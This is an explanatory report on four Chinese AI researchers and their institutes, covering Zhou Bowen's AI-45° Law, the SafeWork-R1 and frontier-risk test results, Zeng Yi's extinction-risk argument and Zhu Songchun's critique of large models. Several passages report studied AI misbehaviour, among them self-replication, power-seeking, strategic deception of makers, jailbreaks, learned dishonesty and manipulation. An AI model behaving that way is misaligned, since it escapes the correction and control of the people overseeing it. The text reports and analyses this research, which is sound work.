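# Chinese AI academics and institutes on balancing capability and safety

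## The four researchers, their institutes and their ties to the state

Four researchers are prominent in China's public debate about how to balance the development of artificial intelligence (AI) with safety. Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, wants safety to improve at the same rate as capability, a principle he calls the AI-45° Law. Zeng Yi, a computer scientist, signed a 2023 statement that put the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Xue Lan, a scholar of public policy at Tsinghua University, argues for "agile governance", meaning regulation that starts light and changes as the technology does. Zhu Songchun, founder of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), thinks the race over large models (neural networks trained on very large amounts of data, such as those behind chatbots) is heading the wrong way.

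Chinese names put the family name first, but English-language papers often put it last, listing the four researchers as Bowen Zhou, Yi Zeng, Lan Xue and Song-Chun Zhu.

### Careers, institutes and posts

Zhou took over Shanghai AI Laboratory in July 2024. He had been chief scientist of IBM's Watson Group and then head of AI research at the online retailer JD.com, according to the *Profile* of the laboratory by MERICS, a German think tank on China. He was still the laboratory's director and chief scientist in September 2026, when 江's *周伯文：科学研究是下一个编程* (2026) reported on a speech Zhou gave in Shanghai. MERICS counts the laboratory among China's "New R&D Institutes", well-resourced, state-backed bodies that compete for leading scientists.

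The laboratory both builds AI and tests it for danger. MERICS credits it with benchmarks that measure how well language models match human values, resist attacks and refuse to help with weapons of mass destruction. It also leads Chinese work on standards for such models. In July 2026 it launched a research platform meant to take a scientist from hypothesis to physical experiment, as 范 and 江 reported in *上海人工智能实验室主任周伯文：中国在全球AI治理中展现大国担当* (2026). Zhou's stated priority that month was capability. He told reporters that research would be "the next coding" and that AI completed only about 3% of real research tasks from start to finish, a figure he wants the laboratory to raise. 黄's *WAIC大咖说* (2026), which reports those remarks, calls him chief scientist of "Pujiang Laboratory", another name for the same institution in the Chinese press.

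Zeng changed his main post in 2026. In January, *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, introduced him in a dialogue on superintelligence as a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state's largest research organisation (彭 and 曾, *为何全球关注超级人工智能（连线评论员）*, 2026). By July he was a chair professor at Renmin University in Beijing, according to the news site Guancha (观察者网, *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在*, 2026).

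Zeng remained dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which he founded, throughout the move. The institute's short English name, Beijing-AISI, resembles those of the AI safety institutes that the British and American governments set up, but the institute is not China's national counterpart to them. Zeng has also directed a Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment. Superalignment means work on keeping AI that surpasses people in line with human aims. The city government's science commission awards the title "Beijing Key Laboratory".

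Zeng is linked to the national government through his committee posts. SCAI's *Yi ZENG* (2025), published by the organisers of a Singapore AI conference, listed him in April 2025 as a board member of the National Governance Committee for Next Generation Artificial Intelligence. An older profile, TU Wien's *Yi Zeng*, places that committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology. By November 2026 he also chaired the AI committee of the World Internet Conference, which China's internet regulator holds every year in Wuzhen. The Star's *China creates AI advisory body, with Alibaba Cloud founder as chief expert* (2024) reported that when the conference created the committee that year, its chief expert was the founder of Alibaba Cloud and its members included delegates from American companies such as the chipmaker AMD.

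Xue has the closest formal ties to government of the four. He chairs the national committee on which Zeng sits. Translators use both "governance committee" and "expert committee" for this same body. It wrote a set of AI governance principles in 2019 and a code of AI ethics in 2021, neither of which is legally binding. A note published with *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (2026), a translated speech from the summer, confirms that he is the chair, as does CGAIG's *Xue Lan* (2026), his July biography at a Fudan University centre.

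His other government post is less certain than the chairmanship. The University of Hong Kong (HKU) lists him as a counsellor of the State Council, China's cabinet. Counsellors are advisers whom the premier appoints, and they run no department. CGAIG's July biography omits the post but includes his role as convener of a State Council panel that appraises public administration as an academic discipline. He may still be a counsellor despite the omission.

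Xue works at Tsinghua, a public university in Beijing, where he is dean of Schwarzman College, which teaches an international master's programme, and of the Institute for AI International Governance. The business newspaper 21st Century Business Herald (21世纪经济报道) gave him both titles in November in *专访薛澜：AI治理是全球公共产品* (2026). The institute studies how states might govern AI together and takes part in the diplomacy. On 11 February 2025, during the AI Action Summit in Paris, it helped run an official side event for a new Chinese network of AI research bodies, as 光明网 reported in *“人工智能技术及其应用进展”专题边会在巴黎举行* (2026).

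Zhu spent most of his career in the United States, where he was a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles. He returned to China in 2020 and founded BIGAI, a nonprofit institute with state backing. It pursues an approach he calls "small data, big task", in which a system learns many open-ended tasks from little data. He is also dean of Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence and its School of Intelligence Science, according to Yuan (2025) in the January interview *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*. Yuan adds that Zhu belongs to the 14th National Committee of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), whose term runs from 2023 to 2028. The CPPCC cannot pass laws, but it meets in full once a year and its members submit proposals to the government.

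### Neither officials nor outsiders

Ministries and regulators, not the holders of these posts, have the power to issue rules, block products and fine companies. But the four researchers are not independent critics either, because the state helps fund their institutes, appoints some of them to committees and often provides the platforms where they speak.

The science forum at the 2026 World AI Conference (WAIC) illustrates these ties. WAIC takes place in Shanghai every July and has high official rank. Xi Jinping gave the keynote address on 17 July, as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs recorded in *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026). The science forum opened the same day. The Ministry of Science and Technology was its "guiding unit", the conference's organising committee hosted it, and Shanghai AI Laboratory organised it, as 龙 and 王 reported in *中外学者共议AI能力边界与安全底线*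 (2026). A guiding unit at a Chinese event normally lends its authority and leaves the work to others. Zhou, who heads the state-backed laboratory, gave the forum's keynote speech.

The arrangement allowed speakers to talk bluntly about safety. Gao Xinbo, president of Xidian University, told the forum that adding guardrails to a finished model no longer works, because a system that can reason and plan can find the gaps and deceive strategically. Sören Mindermann, a researcher at Cambridge, proposed removing the most dangerous knowledge about pandemics from training data. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist, warned by video of serious danger from reckless decisions about AI. The ministry was evidently willing to lend its name to this discussion, but doing so did not mean it adopted any of the proposals.

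Xue moves between international forums and Party media more visibly than the other three. On 30 April 2026 he and Zeng spoke on Capitol Hill in Washington at Senator Bernie Sanders's event on existential risks from AI, and Xue's Tsinghua institute published an account of the speakers' joint warning (I-AIIG, 2026). *Leading Global AI Governance by Expanding the Supply of International Public Goods* (Xue and Chen, 2026) appeared in the theory pages of *People's Daily* on 20 August. His co-author, Chen Ying, is a research fellow at a centre for the study of Xi Jinping Thought. The Washington speech did not commit Beijing to anything. The newspaper article is closer to the official line, since the Party uses the theory pages to explain its policies, but it is the work of two academics and not a policy document.

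The four researchers' ties to the state affect how to read everything they say. Much of the record comes from state-run outlets. Even Yuan's interview, in which Zhu attacks the fashion for large models, appeared on a site belonging to the state-run China News Service. Their statements in these outlets show which opinions a well-placed researcher can voice in China. If they do not criticise a government policy, that is weak evidence that they agree with it.

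### Two problems of translation

The Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security", which English-speaking AI researchers usually distinguish. Safety means that a system does not cause harm through its own faults, including, at the extreme, a loss of control in which people can no longer correct it or shut it down. Security means protection against hostile people, such as hackers or spies, and in government language it also covers the security of the state. A reader who finds "AI safety" in a translated Chinese regulation may assume that the regulation deals with loss of control when it deals with cyberattacks or forbidden political content.

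Zeng gave an interview at Wuzhen in November 2026 on the relation between development and *anquan*, which 邢 published in *乌镇声音｜曾毅：“安全这件事，鱼与熊掌可以兼得”* (2026). Zeng mostly discussed whether a model can be made very safe without getting worse at solving problems, and governments warning companies and each other of hazards they have found. Translating the subject as "development and security" makes it sound like national defence.

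Translators disagree on how to render *anquan*, even for official bodies and texts. The Chinese name of the network that held the Paris event translates as "China AI Development and *Anquan* Research Network". Its English name, which MIRI uses in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), is the China AI Safety & Development Association. The English name translates *anquan* as "safety", though "security" was possible, and puts it before "development". The English summary of Yao's *New Coordinates for Global AI Governance, Read Through a Single Statement* (2026), a commentary on the statement that came out of WAIC, uses "development and security". An English reader could take "safety" and "security" for two different concerns, and the only reliable way to tell which concern is meant is to check what harm the text describes.

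The second problem is that the term *tongyong rengong zhineng* is ambiguous. It is the standard Chinese term for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human abilities, but it can also mean "general-purpose AI", a system useful for many tasks. In the English version of Yuan's interview from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the translator chose "general purpose", reasoning that Chinese writers usually mean broadly capable AI rather than AI that resembles human cognition. If a city plan promises support for *tongyong rengong zhineng*, an English headline about a Chinese race to AGI may therefore misrepresent a programme for useful software as a bid for human-level machines.

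Zhu is an exception to the translator's rule, even in the interview where the translator applies it. He says such a system must be able to complete an unlimited range of tasks, find for itself what needs doing, and act on its own values instead of passively following data. He also compares its powers of expression with those of people. This description is much closer to AGI than to a versatile product, so "general purpose AI" understates his ambition. The right translation depends on the context in which each speaker uses the term.

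### Coordinating development and security

The Chinese leadership has a standing formula for this subject, *tongchou fazhan he anquan*, or "coordinating development and security". *Tongchou* means to plan several things as one whole, so under the formula, officials should pursue growth and security together without postponing either.

The formula was in use before it was applied to AI. In April 2014 Xi Jinping told the first meeting of the Central National Security Commission, a Party body, that development is the foundation of security and security the condition for development. His report to the Party's 19th National Congress in October 2017 contained the formula itself and called it a major principle of the Party's rule. The government adopted it in its planning in March 2021, when the national legislature approved the 14th Five-Year Plan with a part under that heading, covering food,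 energy, finance and public order, among other matters. China's interim rules for generative AI services, issued in July 2023, use a close variant, committing the state to giving development and security equal weight.

The formula grew out of national security policy, so *anquan* has a broader meaning there than "AI safety" does in English. It covers the risk that a model escapes control, but also the risk that China falls behind a rival or that a chatbot spreads political dissent. An official can invoke *anquan* in good faith to justify stricter model testing, tighter censorship or more spending on domestic chips.

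The formula also does not settle what should happen when security and development conflict. It sets no rate at which security should grow and no point at which development should stop. At Wuzhen, Zeng objected to the common view that the two need to be balanced, and said that they should advance side by side. He cited research, including his own team's, that he said shows no real loss of problem-solving ability in a very safe model. If that holds generally, the formula is easy to follow, but if it fails for some dangerous capability, somebody has to choose between the two aims.

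At WAIC in July 2026, Zhou praised the leadership for holding to the formula with a consistency he called rare, and contrasted this with the swings between America's two parties and the disagreements among European states, as 范 and 江 reported. Zhou directs a state-backed laboratory, so his praise is weak evidence of how well the policy works. But it shows how a researcher can use the formula, because presenting safety work as part of what the leadership already wants lets Zhou ask for more of it without appearing to criticise anyone.

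## Zhou Bowen's AI-45° Law: safety and capability rising together

Zhou set out the AI-45° Law at WAIC on 4 July 2024, the month he took over Shanghai AI Laboratory. He argued that AI was developing lopsidedly, which left it "lame". *让人工智能既“聪明”又可信* (2024), an article in the Shanghai newspaper Xinmin Evening News, describes the graph he showed. Capability, on the horizontal axis, was growing exponentially. Safety, on the vertical axis, consisted of scattered techniques such as safety labels, guardrails and red-teaming (in which testers attack a model to find its faults), which developers mostly applied after building a model.

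Zhou blamed unequal investment, saying that safety lacked talent, commercial drive and computing power, according to Barchart's *Closure Ceremony of WAIC 2024* (2024), a press release from the organisers. He put safety's share of investment at only 1%, as Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI conference points to China's large role* (2024) reported. Even if that figure is right, it measures effort rather than results, since what a safety technique costs may not reflect how well it works.

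Zhou's remedy was for AI to develop roughly along a 45° line on his graph over the long run, gaining one unit of safety for each unit of capability. He accepted short deviations to either side, but not long ones. He said a long stretch above the line would hold back development and industrial use. Xinhua Silk Road's *"AI-45° Law" balances safety, performance for sustainable global AI development* (2025), an article from the state news agency's business service, repeated the rule a year later without specifying how long a deviation could last.

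The upper limit on safety is unusual because Zhou also said that AI needs a technical system that puts safety first, which would not normally involve a cap. The cap makes sense if "too safe" means something like a chatbot that refuses ordinary medical questions, but it makes less sense for protection against catastrophe, since few people would object to having too much of it.

### The paper of December 2024

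*Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) develops the speech into a position paper, and Zhou is one of its four authors. The paper keeps his axes and diagonal. It uses the term "crippled AI" for AI below the diagonal, where capability has run ahead of safety. It gives no units for either axis and no width for the band around the diagonal in which short swings are acceptable.

They also add two kinds of limit. A red line marks a danger that AI must never reach because the harm could be catastrophic and irreversible. The paper takes five red lines from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, who agreed on them in Beijing in March 2024:

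- copying or improving itself without human approval
- seeking undue power
- helping people to build weapons of mass destruction
- carrying out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own
- deceiving its makers or regulators about whether it could cross any of the other lines

A yellow line is an early-warning threshold before a red line. Yang and colleagues consider basic testing enough for systems below the yellow line, but want stricter safeguards and stronger evidence of safety for systems above it.

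The technical part of the paper is a "Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI", which sorts safety methods into three layers. Yang and colleagues based the layers on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between noticing that two things go together, finding out what happens when someone changes one of them, and working out what would have happened otherwise.

The lowest layer, approximate alignment, covers training a model to behave as people prefer. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and training rewards the main model for answers the second model rates highly. The result is approximate because the main model learns which answers people liked but not necessarily why, and it may behave badly in situations the comparisons did not cover.

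In the intervenable layer, people can change a system's internal workings and observe the effect. For example, researchers can alter one part of a model's internal activity while it handles a dangerous request. If the model then refuses a request it previously complied with, that part helped to cause the behaviour.

A reflectable system, at the top of the ladder, examines its own conduct. One method is counterfactual reasoning, or comparing what would follow from different actions. An AI agent about to delete files might compare deleting them, asking permission and doing nothing, and decide against deletion if it risked serious harm. Zhou said in 2024 that most existing work was on the lowest layer, with some attempts at the middle one, so the top layer was a research goal. Gao Xinbo's warning about strategic deception applies especially to such systems.

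The authors then define five levels of trustworthiness: perception, reasoning, decision-making, autonomy and collaboration. A driverless car, for example, needs trustworthy perception to spot a pedestrian, reasoning to predict where the pedestrian will walk and decision-making to brake in time. Autonomy matters once a system works for long periods without supervision, and collaboration matters once several systems work with one another and with people. These levels could help a regulator decide what to test, but they do not supply the missing units for the safety axis, because they rank kinds of trust without measuring amounts of it.

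### What the angle measures

Whether a system meets the law depends on the units used to measure capability and safety. Suppose a system scores 40 on both, and a year later scores 70 for capability and 50 for safety. Capability has risen by 30 points and safety by 10, so the slope is one third and the angle is about 18°, well short of the required 45°. If another tester doubles the safety scale, the same safety results become 80 and 100, and the angle becomes about 34°. Tripling the original safety scale makes the angle exactly 45°, even though the system has behaved identically in every case. Until someone fixes the scales, no one can say definitely whether a developer has complied with the law.

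A second difficulty is that equal rates of improvement do not produce equal levels. If another invented system goes from capability 60 and safety 20 to capability 80 and safety 40, it has improved at exactly 45°, but its safety is still 40 points below its capability. Zhou complained that safety already lagged far behind, and that gap will remain if the two improve at the same rate from now on.

To close the gap, safety has to rise faster than capability. Going from (80, 40) to (90, 90), for example, would take an angle of about 79°. If "above 45°" refers to the direction of travel, a long catch-up would break the law. If it refers to the system's position on the graph, a system below the diagonal can climb steeply towards it without breaking the law. The second reading fits Zhou's complaint better, but under it the law requires equal levels of safety and capability, and requires equal rates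 only for a system already on the diagonal.

One way to fix the scales is to define a safety score of 70 as enough protection for a system with a capability score of 70. Every point on the diagonal would then represent a system that is safe enough for what it can do. The difficulty would be deciding how much protection is enough, which can't be read off the graph.

The law is least clear about what should happen when safety research stalls. If the system at (70, 50) gains no more safety despite its developers' efforts, each further gain in capability takes it further below the diagonal. The rule against staying there for long implies that developers should eventually pause capability work until safety catches up, but Yang and colleagues do not say so. They set no time limit, and above the yellow line they want stricter assurance rather than a halt. The red lines are absolute, but a developer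 could stay below the diagonal for years before reaching one.

### SafeWork-R1

Shanghai AI Lab's *SafeWork-R1* (2025) describes the lab's most direct attempt to put the law into practice, a model built on Qwen2.5-VL-72B, Alibaba's model for text and images. The researchers first trained it on examples of long step-by-step reasoning. They then used reinforcement learning in two stages, which was the core of the method. The first stage trained only general ability, and the second trained safety, values and general ability together, with separate models called verifiers grading the answers. Later training shortened the model's reasoning and taught it to check facts by searching.

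The researchers put capability first because they had noticed that a model tends to lose its safety training when it moves on to harder tasks, and that a more capable model is better at recognising a risky request. Stage one does not aim at a 45° path, but it falls within the short swings that Zhou allows.

| Test | Base model | SafeWork-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of four safety tests | 63.4 | 89.2 |
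| Spotting danger when text and image are each harmless alone | 38.2 | 90.5 |
| Answering harmless requests that sound dangerous | 91.2 | 99.2 |
| Average of five general reasoning tests | 61.2 | 68.9 |
| Olympiad-level problems | 40.4 | 59.9 |
| Following instructions | 86.3 | 74.9 |

These results support a modest version of Zhou's claim. One course of training raised both safety and reasoning, and the model did not become safer by refusing everything. In tests that involved searching for facts, its accuracy rose from 26% to 43%, while the share of answers that were both wrong and confident fell from 43% to 8%. The laboratory also reports joint gains from the same method on three other base models. But the score for following instructions fell by more than 11 points, which the laboratory describes as no significant drop.

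The results on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, warrant more caution. The share of harmless responses rose from 79% to 95% in single exchanges and from 61% to 90% in longer conversations. The laboratory scored the responses with its own safety verifier, which had also supplied rewards during training, and a model trained on a verifier's rewards will probably score well on that verifier. When the researchers read some of the conversations, they found harmful content that the verifier had not scored as very harmful.

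Shanghai AI Lab plotted the model's safety against its capability at successive points in training and concluded that the two rose in tandem, "achieving the AI-45° Law". Rising in tandem is a much weaker condition than rising at 45°, since any increase in both meets it. By the averages in the table, safety rose by 25.8 points and capability by 7.7, which would give an angle of about 73° on a plot. Adding the instruction-following test to the capability average raises the angle to about 80°. But points on unrelated tests are not a common unit, so no angle calculated this way, even exactly 45°, can show whether the model followed the law.

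The laboratory also uses "safety" broadly in this work, to include good values and trustworthiness. The tests in the table mostly measure how a model answers risky or innocent questions, so a good score is weak evidence about whether people could correct or shut down a far more capable system.

### Testing for the red lines

The laboratory looks for more extreme dangers in a separate programme, which covers other developers' models. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, also from July 2025, reports tests of 18 models from companies including Alibaba, DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The tests follow a framework that the laboratory wrote with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. For each danger, the researchers consider where the system operates, who or what poses the threat, and which abilities the harm would require. In one hacking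 test, they imagined an attacker with some knowledge and gave the model a computer with hacking tools and an internet connection.

They then sort models into zones. Green means developers can manage the risk with routine monitoring. Yellow means the model needs stronger safeguards and controlled release. Red means suspending development, deployment or both until the risk comes down.

| Danger | Result in July 2025 |
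|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | All models green |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | All models green |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models yellow |
| Biological and chemical risks | Yellow a possibility for most models |
| Collusion between AI agents | No zone |

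Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, did worse on self-replication and deception. The researchers did not assign collusion a zone because it depends on how many systems interact and can't be judged from a single model's capability alone. No model reached the red zone, but that result depends on where the researchers drew the boundaries, which they called preliminary.

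Newer models had gradually lower safety scores on cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion. This is some evidence that capability was still advancing faster than safety a year after Zhou complained of it in his speech. The results don't measure the 45° relation, however, because Shanghai AI Lab scored each model's capability relative to the others in the group. On each test, the weakest model gets 0 and the strongest gets 1, and the researchers average the results. Adding a stronger model lowers the other models' scores even if they haven't changed. The scale therefore can't track progress over several years, though it can rank the models in one study.

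*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated five of the seven areas in February, leaving out biological and chemical risks and collusion. It reports tests of 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its summary table has no zones, so it does not show whether the newer models had moved closer to the red zone. The paper also does not calculate how fast safety improved relative to capability.

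The update is more useful on how safety fails and what repairs it. Liu and colleagues found that a model could become dishonest about unrelated subjects when as little as 1% to 5% of its training data was flawed. Reasoning models had also become much more persuasive than earlier generations, but one training method reduced the effect of manipulation on opinions by up to 62% without reducing general ability. Reminders to behave safely gave only superficial protection to agents that had learned unsafe shortcuts from their own experience. Safety and capability rose together where the researchers had a good technique, but they did not have one for every danger.

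The zones also go further than the 2024 paper because they specify when a developer should stop. But they do not fill the gap in the law, since they depend on whether the present risk is manageable, not on whether safety is keeping pace with capability. A developer whose safety research had stalled could keep building as long as its models stayed in the green zone.

### Climbing a mountain

In July 2026 Zhou told reporters that people used to see development and safety as a tug of war, but that he now preferred to think of climbing a mountain, as 范 and 江 reported. Every step up needs safe ground underfoot, he said, and climbers should neither ignore danger to reach the summit nor stand still for the sake of safety.

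The climbing comparison is stricter than the law, which tolerates short periods below the line, whereas a climber can fall at a single bad step. Zhou gave a reason for such caution in the same interview. Besides the risks of AI as a tool, such as cyberattacks, he spoke of risks from AI as a thinking agent, which he likened to a tiger cub that looks sweet when small but may turn on people once grown. A danger of that kind can stay hidden until late in AI's development.

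One objection to the AI-45° Law is that development and safety sometimes conflict. The SafeWork-R1 researchers found that harder training eroded safety and that the finished model followed instructions less well. Better engineering may remove conflicts like these, but others are harder to remove. For example, filtering dangerous pandemic knowledge out of training data, as Mindermann proposed, would make a model safer but could make it less useful to people developing vaccines.

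Zhou's warning against standing still is reasonable if he means a general halt to AI research. It would be wrong as a rule for every system, because developers who can find no safe way forward have to stop or turn back. His own laboratory's framework already requires a model in the red zone to wait until its developers have reduced the danger.

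## Zeng Yi on extinction risk and Zhu Songchun on the race over large models

Zhou's law assumes that AI will keep getting more capable and that safety research can keep pace with it. Zeng doubts that safety research can keep pace, because nobody yet knows how to make an AI safe if it is far more intelligent than people. Zhu thinks large models will not lead to AGI however much companies spend on them, so he doubts that the industry is making the right kind of progress.

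Zeng's argument is about what a superintelligence might do to people, while Zhu's is about whether the usual method of building AI will produce AGI, so both could be right. Zeng also has doubts about that method. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports that his team believes only AI modelled on the human brain and on natural evolution will truly benefit people.

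### The 2023 statement and its Chinese signatories

In May 2023 Zeng signed the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It holds that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other dangers to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. The centre wanted to make it easier for experts to voice their worst fears and to show them how many others shared those fears.

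Signatories accepted that the risk is real and that reducing it deserves a very high priority. The sentence leaves open how likely extinction is, how soon it might happen, what kind of AI would cause it and what governments should do. It includes no call to stop building AI, so the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could sign it and go on developing more powerful models.

Three Chinese researchers, Zeng and the Tsinghua academics Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan, were among more than 370 signatories at the launch, according to the technology news site TechNode. The centre's list also includes Jianyi Zhang of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute. Four names are too few to show what Chinese scientists in general believe. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the search company Baidu, is another who fears advanced AI but also criticises large models, which he says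 cannot truly understand the physical world.

MIRI records that Zeng had already signed *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from March 2023. The letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. This demanded more than the one-sentence statement, which a developer could comply with by spending more on safety, without stopping any training.

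### Zeng's argument, premise by premise

Zeng gave his reasons in a briefing to the United Nations Security Council on 18 July 2023. He published the text as *AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023). It contains separate arguments about the near and distant future.

The near-term argument does not require AI to be intelligent. Zeng told the Council that current systems process information without understanding it, and have no grasp of human life or death. People rely on them anyway, and nobody has found a way to protect people from AI that exploits human weaknesses. He did not explain how this could cause extinction, but his recommendations suggest it could happen through war. He wanted humans to keep the final decision on using nuclear weapons, and he did not want governments to automate diplomacy or let AI decide to kill. A program that understands nothing could still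 cause a disaster by writing a false report that deceives a tired officer during a nuclear crisis.

The long-term argument concerns superintelligence. Zeng has added to it since 2023, and its premises are these:

- People may build an AI whose intelligence is far beyond their own.
- Such a system would see people as people see ants, as Zeng put it in an interview in March 2024.
- Nobody has given it a practical reason to protect people, and finding one may take decades.
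- Nobody has scientific evidence, or a practical method, for keeping it safe enough to avoid catastrophe. Zeng added this at Senator Sanders's event in April 2026.

Zeng concludes that the risk of extinction will remain until someone solves the problem. His argument has a gap, because having no reason to protect people doesn't imply having a reason to harm them. The comparison with ants helps to fill this gap, since builders who don't hate ants will still pour concrete over a nest that is in the way. In the same interview, Zeng mentioned that many people expect a superintelligence to compete with humans for resources. If it did, it could kill people through indifference alone.

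Even with the gap filled, the argument does not establish a probability. It places the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show that a superintelligence is safe before building it. This is reasonable when a mistake could be irreversible. But the argument will not persuade people who think superintelligence is impossible or centuries away, because they reject its opening premise.

The United Nations' meeting summary, *Artificial Intelligence*, differs slightly from Zeng's published text. It attributes both the near-term and the long-term risk to AI's use of human weakness and omits the point about practical reasons. The published text is the better guide to his argument because the omitted reason makes superintelligence a separate problem.

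Zeng has not softened this view. Guancha reported that at the World Peace Forum in Beijing on 4 July 2026, he repeated that the risk of extinction remained and said that people must never forget their responsibility to control AI. He was more optimistic at Wuzhen that November, where he said that a very safe model need not be worse at solving problems. That claim concerned models that researchers can already test, so it does not contradict his warning about systems that nobody has built.

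### Super co-alignment

In 2023 Zeng proposed that the Security Council set up a working group on AI. He also suggested that people might have to change how they treat one another, other species and the environment. This suggestion follows from his argument, because if a superintelligence learns from human conduct how the strong should treat the weak, the way people treat animals sets it a bad example.

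He has since turned the idea into a research programme. In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) object to methods in which people simply impose their values on a more intelligent system. They propose two kinds of protection. The first is external oversight, in which automated tools check and correct the system but humans make the final decisions. The second is internal to the system, which would develop a sense of itself, learn to tell its own point of view from other people's, and use that ability to work out what they need and to care about it. Humans and AI would then shape shared values together over time.

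The inner part is meant to supply the missing reason to protect people. Its weakness is that empathy is hard to verify. A system that models other people's minds well can use that skill to help or manipulate them, and a tester who sees only kind behaviour can't be sure which it will do once it no longer needs human approval. The outer part is meant to catch such a failure, but it depends on people being able to oversee something much more intelligent than they are, which is the original problem. Shared values are also hard to reconcile with Zeng's insistence on control, because he would have to say who decides when the AI disagrees.

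Three of the paper's sixteen authors work at Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, where Zhu is dean. Zhu also wants to build values into AI systems, but he came to the idea through a theory of intelligence, not fear of extinction.

### "Small data, big task"

Zhu once helped to build the data-heavy approach to AI that he now attacks. In 2005, at the Lotus Hill Institute in China, he created a large collection of labelled images for training computers to see, according to BIGAI's *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破* (2025). He later decided that big datasets and specialised models would not be enough to create real intelligence.

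Zhu calls the usual approach "big data, small task". A developer trains a model on an enormous number of examples towards one fixed goal, such as naming the object in a picture or predicting the next word in a text. Under "small data, big task", the system gets few examples but faces an open-ended range of tasks, so it has to understand causes, physical objects and people's intentions. A child who sees a friend spill milk, for example, can fetch a cloth without having studied thousands of spills.

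The label "small task" fits the image-recognition systems of the 2010s better than current large models. Predicting words is a narrow goal, but a model trained to do it can also translate, write software and answer legal questions. Zhu can still say that developers chose the model's goal, whereas the child noticed for herself that the milk needed wiping up.

That difference is central to his definition of AGI, which requires unlimited tasks, self-set tasks and action driven by values. He explained these criteria further in a July interview with Tencent Technology, 晓静's *朱松纯：中国AI产业，不要被“马斯克信仰”带偏* (2026). Setting tasks means forming a goal, planning, and adjusting the plan when something goes wrong. Being driven by values means knowing why to do something, and what one should and should not do. Zhu also expects AGI to have physical common sense, understand social life and respect human values.

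His framework for building such a system has three parts, called C, U and V. C is the cognitive architecture, which organises information and decisions. U covers abilities such as perception, language, movement and learning. V is the system of values that selects goals. With the spilled milk, C would keep track of the room and the people in it, V would make cleaning up the mess a goal, and U would let the agent find the cloth and wipe the floor. Zhu thinks the parts must develop together, and that adding data cannot take an agent beyond the limits of its architecture, just as no amount of training gives an animal the abilities of another species.

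### Tongtong and the Tong Test

BIGAI's main demonstration of the framework is Tongtong, a simulated little girl. In *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Zhu said she lives and learns continuously in a virtual environment that imitates real physics and social contact. Her desires produce goals, which produce plans and actions. In March 2026, BIGAI presented version 3.0, with upgraded spatial, cognitive and social abilities, along with a related system for controlling robots.

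To measure progress, Zhu's team designed the Tong Test, which assesses abilities and values separately and borrows from the tests doctors use to follow infants' development. 晓静 reported that, by the team's own scoring, some of Tongtong's abilities have reached the level of a five- or six-year-old.

That result shows the programme has produced a working agent, but it is weak evidence that the approach can beat large models. The same institute built the agent and the test, the score covers only some abilities, and a simulated home is far simpler than a real one. A fairer trial would have an outside team give Tongtong and a leading large model the same unfamiliar tasks. Tongtong had not yet become the basis of a self-sustaining business by July 2026, although that is a poor measure of basic research.

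Zhu regards built-in values as a source of safety. In a 2026 brochure, BIGAI promises AGI that is explainable, safe and good for people, and draws the values partly from Chinese philosophy. If Tongtong's successors kept these values, they would have a reason to protect people, which Zeng says is missing. But an agent that sets its own tasks and acts on its own values is harder to restrain than one that waits for instructions, so a mistake in the values would matter more. Zeng fears losing control of the kind of system that Zhu's three marks of AGI describe.

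People may also disagree about which values to build in. Hannas and colleagues found that the Chinese government funds research on giving AI values, partly for safety and partly so that advanced AI reflects the needs of the people and the state. An agent could follow such values faithfully and still act against a citizen who disagrees with the government.

### Zhu wants a different race, not a slower one

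Zhu wants China to build AGI by its own route, though his attacks on the industry can sound like a call for restraint. He told students in July 2026 that the future will certainly be the age of AGI but that they would need patience, according to IT之家's *北京通用人工智能研究院院长朱松纯：AI行业少不了文科生* (2026). In the same remarks, he described AGI as essentially "making people", which is why he thinks the field needs the humanities.

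He also wants the state to organise the work. In its brochure, BIGAI describes its approach as a "new whole-nation system", the official term for concentrating the country's resources on a strategic goal. Professors would explore new ideas, institutes such as BIGAI would combine them into working systems, and laboratories shared with leading companies would apply them to major national needs. China built its first nuclear weapons under an earlier form of this system. Such a programme would be hard to reconcile with a pause like the one Zeng signed up to in 2023.

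### The technical objection and the other charges

Zhu returned to WAIC on 19 July 2026 after seven years away and gave a long speech, published as *AI热潮的回望与反思、思想自主、未来展望* (2026). He objected to large models on technical grounds and complained about waste, imitation and American influence. Each of these criticisms needs its own evidence, because any one could be true while the others are false.

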